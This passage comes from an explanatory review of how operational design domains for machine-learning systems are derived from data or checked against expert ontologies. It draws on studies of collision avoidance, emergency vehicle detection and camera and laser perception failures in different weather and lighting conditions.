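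The invented camera supplier delivered no images of wet nights. With narrow kernels, the derived ODD leaves out wet nights, so the delivery looks complete. With wider kernels, wet days and dry nights might each give wet nights an affinity of 0.3. The combined affinity is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, so a threshold of 0.5 would include wet nights in the ODD even though there are no images of them.

Because the other aircraft always flew level in the vertical encounters, Christensen and colleagues removed its vertical speed from the calculation. A monitor based on the remaining parameters would accept an encounter with a climbing aircraft if the values of those parameters were similar to those in the data.

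Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD also includes unsafe conditions if they are in the records and nobody marks them. In one test, they declared encounters within 300 feet and 8 seconds of closest approach off limits. The derived ODD wrongly accepted 4.2 per cent of new points from that region, and 0.55 per cent after the researchers supplied examples of what to exclude. Someone who knows the hazards has to choose these examples.

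The derived ODD cannot serve as a target distribution either. The revised method merges near-identical records so that repeated measurements do not distort the kernels. A condition seen 10,000 times therefore shapes the boundary no more than one seen once. The program keeps the counts separately, but they show how often each condition was recorded, which may differ from how often it occurs in operation.

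A derived boundary is more useful when the records come from the service in which the system will work. Engineers can then compare it with an expert's ODD. Conditions that only the expert included may need more data, and conditions that appear only in the records may be ones the expert forgot. Discussing EASA's objectives, Christensen and colleagues write that such discrepancies can focus an expert's review but do not replace it.

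### Whether experts can describe a complicated domain

The best argument for starting from data is that experts often cannot describe a domain with many parameters. An experienced pilot may know the usual range of each input to a collision avoidance system but be unable to specify all the combinations that occur. Records can show that certain speeds never occur at certain distances, and may reveal dependencies that no one had noticed.

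But adding parameters also makes the data sparser, as the five-parameter test showed. Experts still have to choose the parameters and decide what counts as close. In the horizontal system, the method treats bearings of −179 and +179 degrees as far apart, although they point in almost the same direction. An engineer who knows the geometry can correct this error, which would remain in a larger dataset.

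It therefore makes sense to let experts set the parameters and their outer limits, and to use records for the dependencies between parameters. Stefani and colleagues describe similar earlier work that used copulas (mathematical descriptions of how quantities vary together) to drop implausible combinations. This is also difficult, because each pair of parameters adds correlations that someone may have to measure.

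A derived ODD also does not answer Ryan and McDermid's objection. They want to know where the trained model works, but a derived ODD shows where the data lie, in terms of parameters that people chose. A model can fail where data are plentiful and work outside the range the data cover.

### Checking a dataset against an ontology

Developers can also keep human concepts and use software to check the data against them. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) does this for an emergency vehicle detector. One ontology divides the vehicles into six categories: ambulances and other medical vehicles, fire vehicles, police vehicles, rescue vehicles, mobile communications vehicles and tow trucks. A second covers image quality, including blur, contrast, lighting and how much of a vehicle is hidden by other objects.

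The researchers labelled each image with these concepts and turned the labels into a searchable graph. Software then counted the images for each concept and showed which concepts were missing. To test whether missing concepts mattered, the researchers trained three detectors on 504 images each. One dataset was complete, one had no tow trucks, and one had no haze.

The detector trained on the complete set identified 15 of 16 tow trucks, and the one trained without tow trucks identified none. This was almost inevitable, because a detector doesn't learn to use a label without examples of it. The haze test was more informative but less decisive. The detector trained on the complete set correctly labelled 10 of 15 hazy images, and the one trained without haze correctly labelled 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the complete set had only 20 hazy images.

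The counts also revealed that the dataset was less balanced than planned. Vonderhaar and colleagues had intended to include 84 images of each category, but a simple query found 103 with medical vehicles and 93 with fire vehicles, because some photographs showed more than one kind.

However, no emergency driver or dispatcher supplied the concepts. The vehicle categories came from Wikipedia and KBpedia, a public knowledge base, and the image-quality concepts came from academic papers. The researchers left rain, snow and reflections for future work. They also assumed equal proportions, since the real mix varies from place to place. A dispatcher would probably have objected that drivers meet far more police cars than mobile communications vehicles.

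### Whether human categories predict failures

Who chooses the categories matters mainly if the categories are related to how networks fail. Recent tests suggest that experts' categories often predict failures in camera systems. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector found fewer vehicles in rain and did worst at night, when it missed pedestrians and buses. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effects among the weather settings. Perception was most unstable when dense fog and a low sun occurred together, so testing each condition alone would have understated the problem.

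Experts' expectations can still be wrong. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tests a Qualcomm system that combines a camera with a laser scanner. Overall, the system missed 0.49 per cent of signs in recordings from more than 60 countries.

| Condition | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| Day | 0.67% |
| Night | 0.17% |
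| Clear weather | 0.52% |
| Moderate rain | 0.34% |
| Heavy snow | 0.27% |
| Fog | 0.72% |

The system missed about four times as many signs by day as at night. A driver would have expected the opposite, but a sensor engineer might not have, because traffic signs have reflective coatings that return a strong laser signal even in darkness. The recordings may also have differed in other ways, for example if the night drives used simpler roads. The result supports Ryan and McDermid's warning against assuming that conditions difficult for people are also difficult for a network. But time of day was still a useful category, because it separated better from worse performance.

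In another 2026 study, *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, researchers defined categories of risky driving images and selected test images from them. Of the selected images, 98.5 per cent revealed a critical failure, compared with 34.0 per cent under random selection. The researchers warn that this measure depends on their definition of risk, so it should not count as an unbiased measure of performance. It shows that the categories helped them find the failures they were looking for, but not how many others they missed.

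In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues start with attributes from an operational design domain, use an AI model to label each image with them, and search for pairs of attributes with unusually high error rates. In one test, a network had to recognise that portraits showed a person. It was right for 94.4 per cent of 202,599 images, but the worst groups the search found were all of people wearing hats. For women in hats, the error rate was 69 per cent.

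Errors by the labelling model partly hid this weakness. The model placed 7,393 images in the group of women in hats, although the true number was 2,947, and the apparent error rate was only 38 per cent. The researchers then checked only 60 images per attribute by hand and used the results to correct the estimate to 61 per cent, which closed most of the gap with the true rate.

In the published figures, people with hats who were not bald appeared in about 5 per cent of the images and accounted for about 38 per cent of the errors. Errors were strongly concentrated in this category, but most occurred outside it and so remained unexplained.

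Gannamaneni and colleagues compared their results with three methods that group failures by a network's internal representations, without any list of attributes. The top group from each method overlapped little with the five worst groups based on known attributes, scoring between 0.11 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. One method found a group of 4,050 images with an error rate of 92 per cent, but the researchers could not tell what the images had in common. Such groups may reveal weaknesses outside the expert's list, or they may be collections of unrelated errors. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which human attributes are easier to interpret but produce very many combinations.

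Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only weaknesses related to the listed attributes. They suggest that the other methods could complement theirs if researchers found better ways to describe the groups.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that is a step towards the probing Ryan and McDermid want. It learns from a perception system's errors and produces readable descriptions of the operating conditions in which they occur, which developers can use to revise the ODD. The method still depends on how well people label the conditions, and it may produce so many groups that reviewing them takes a lot of effort.
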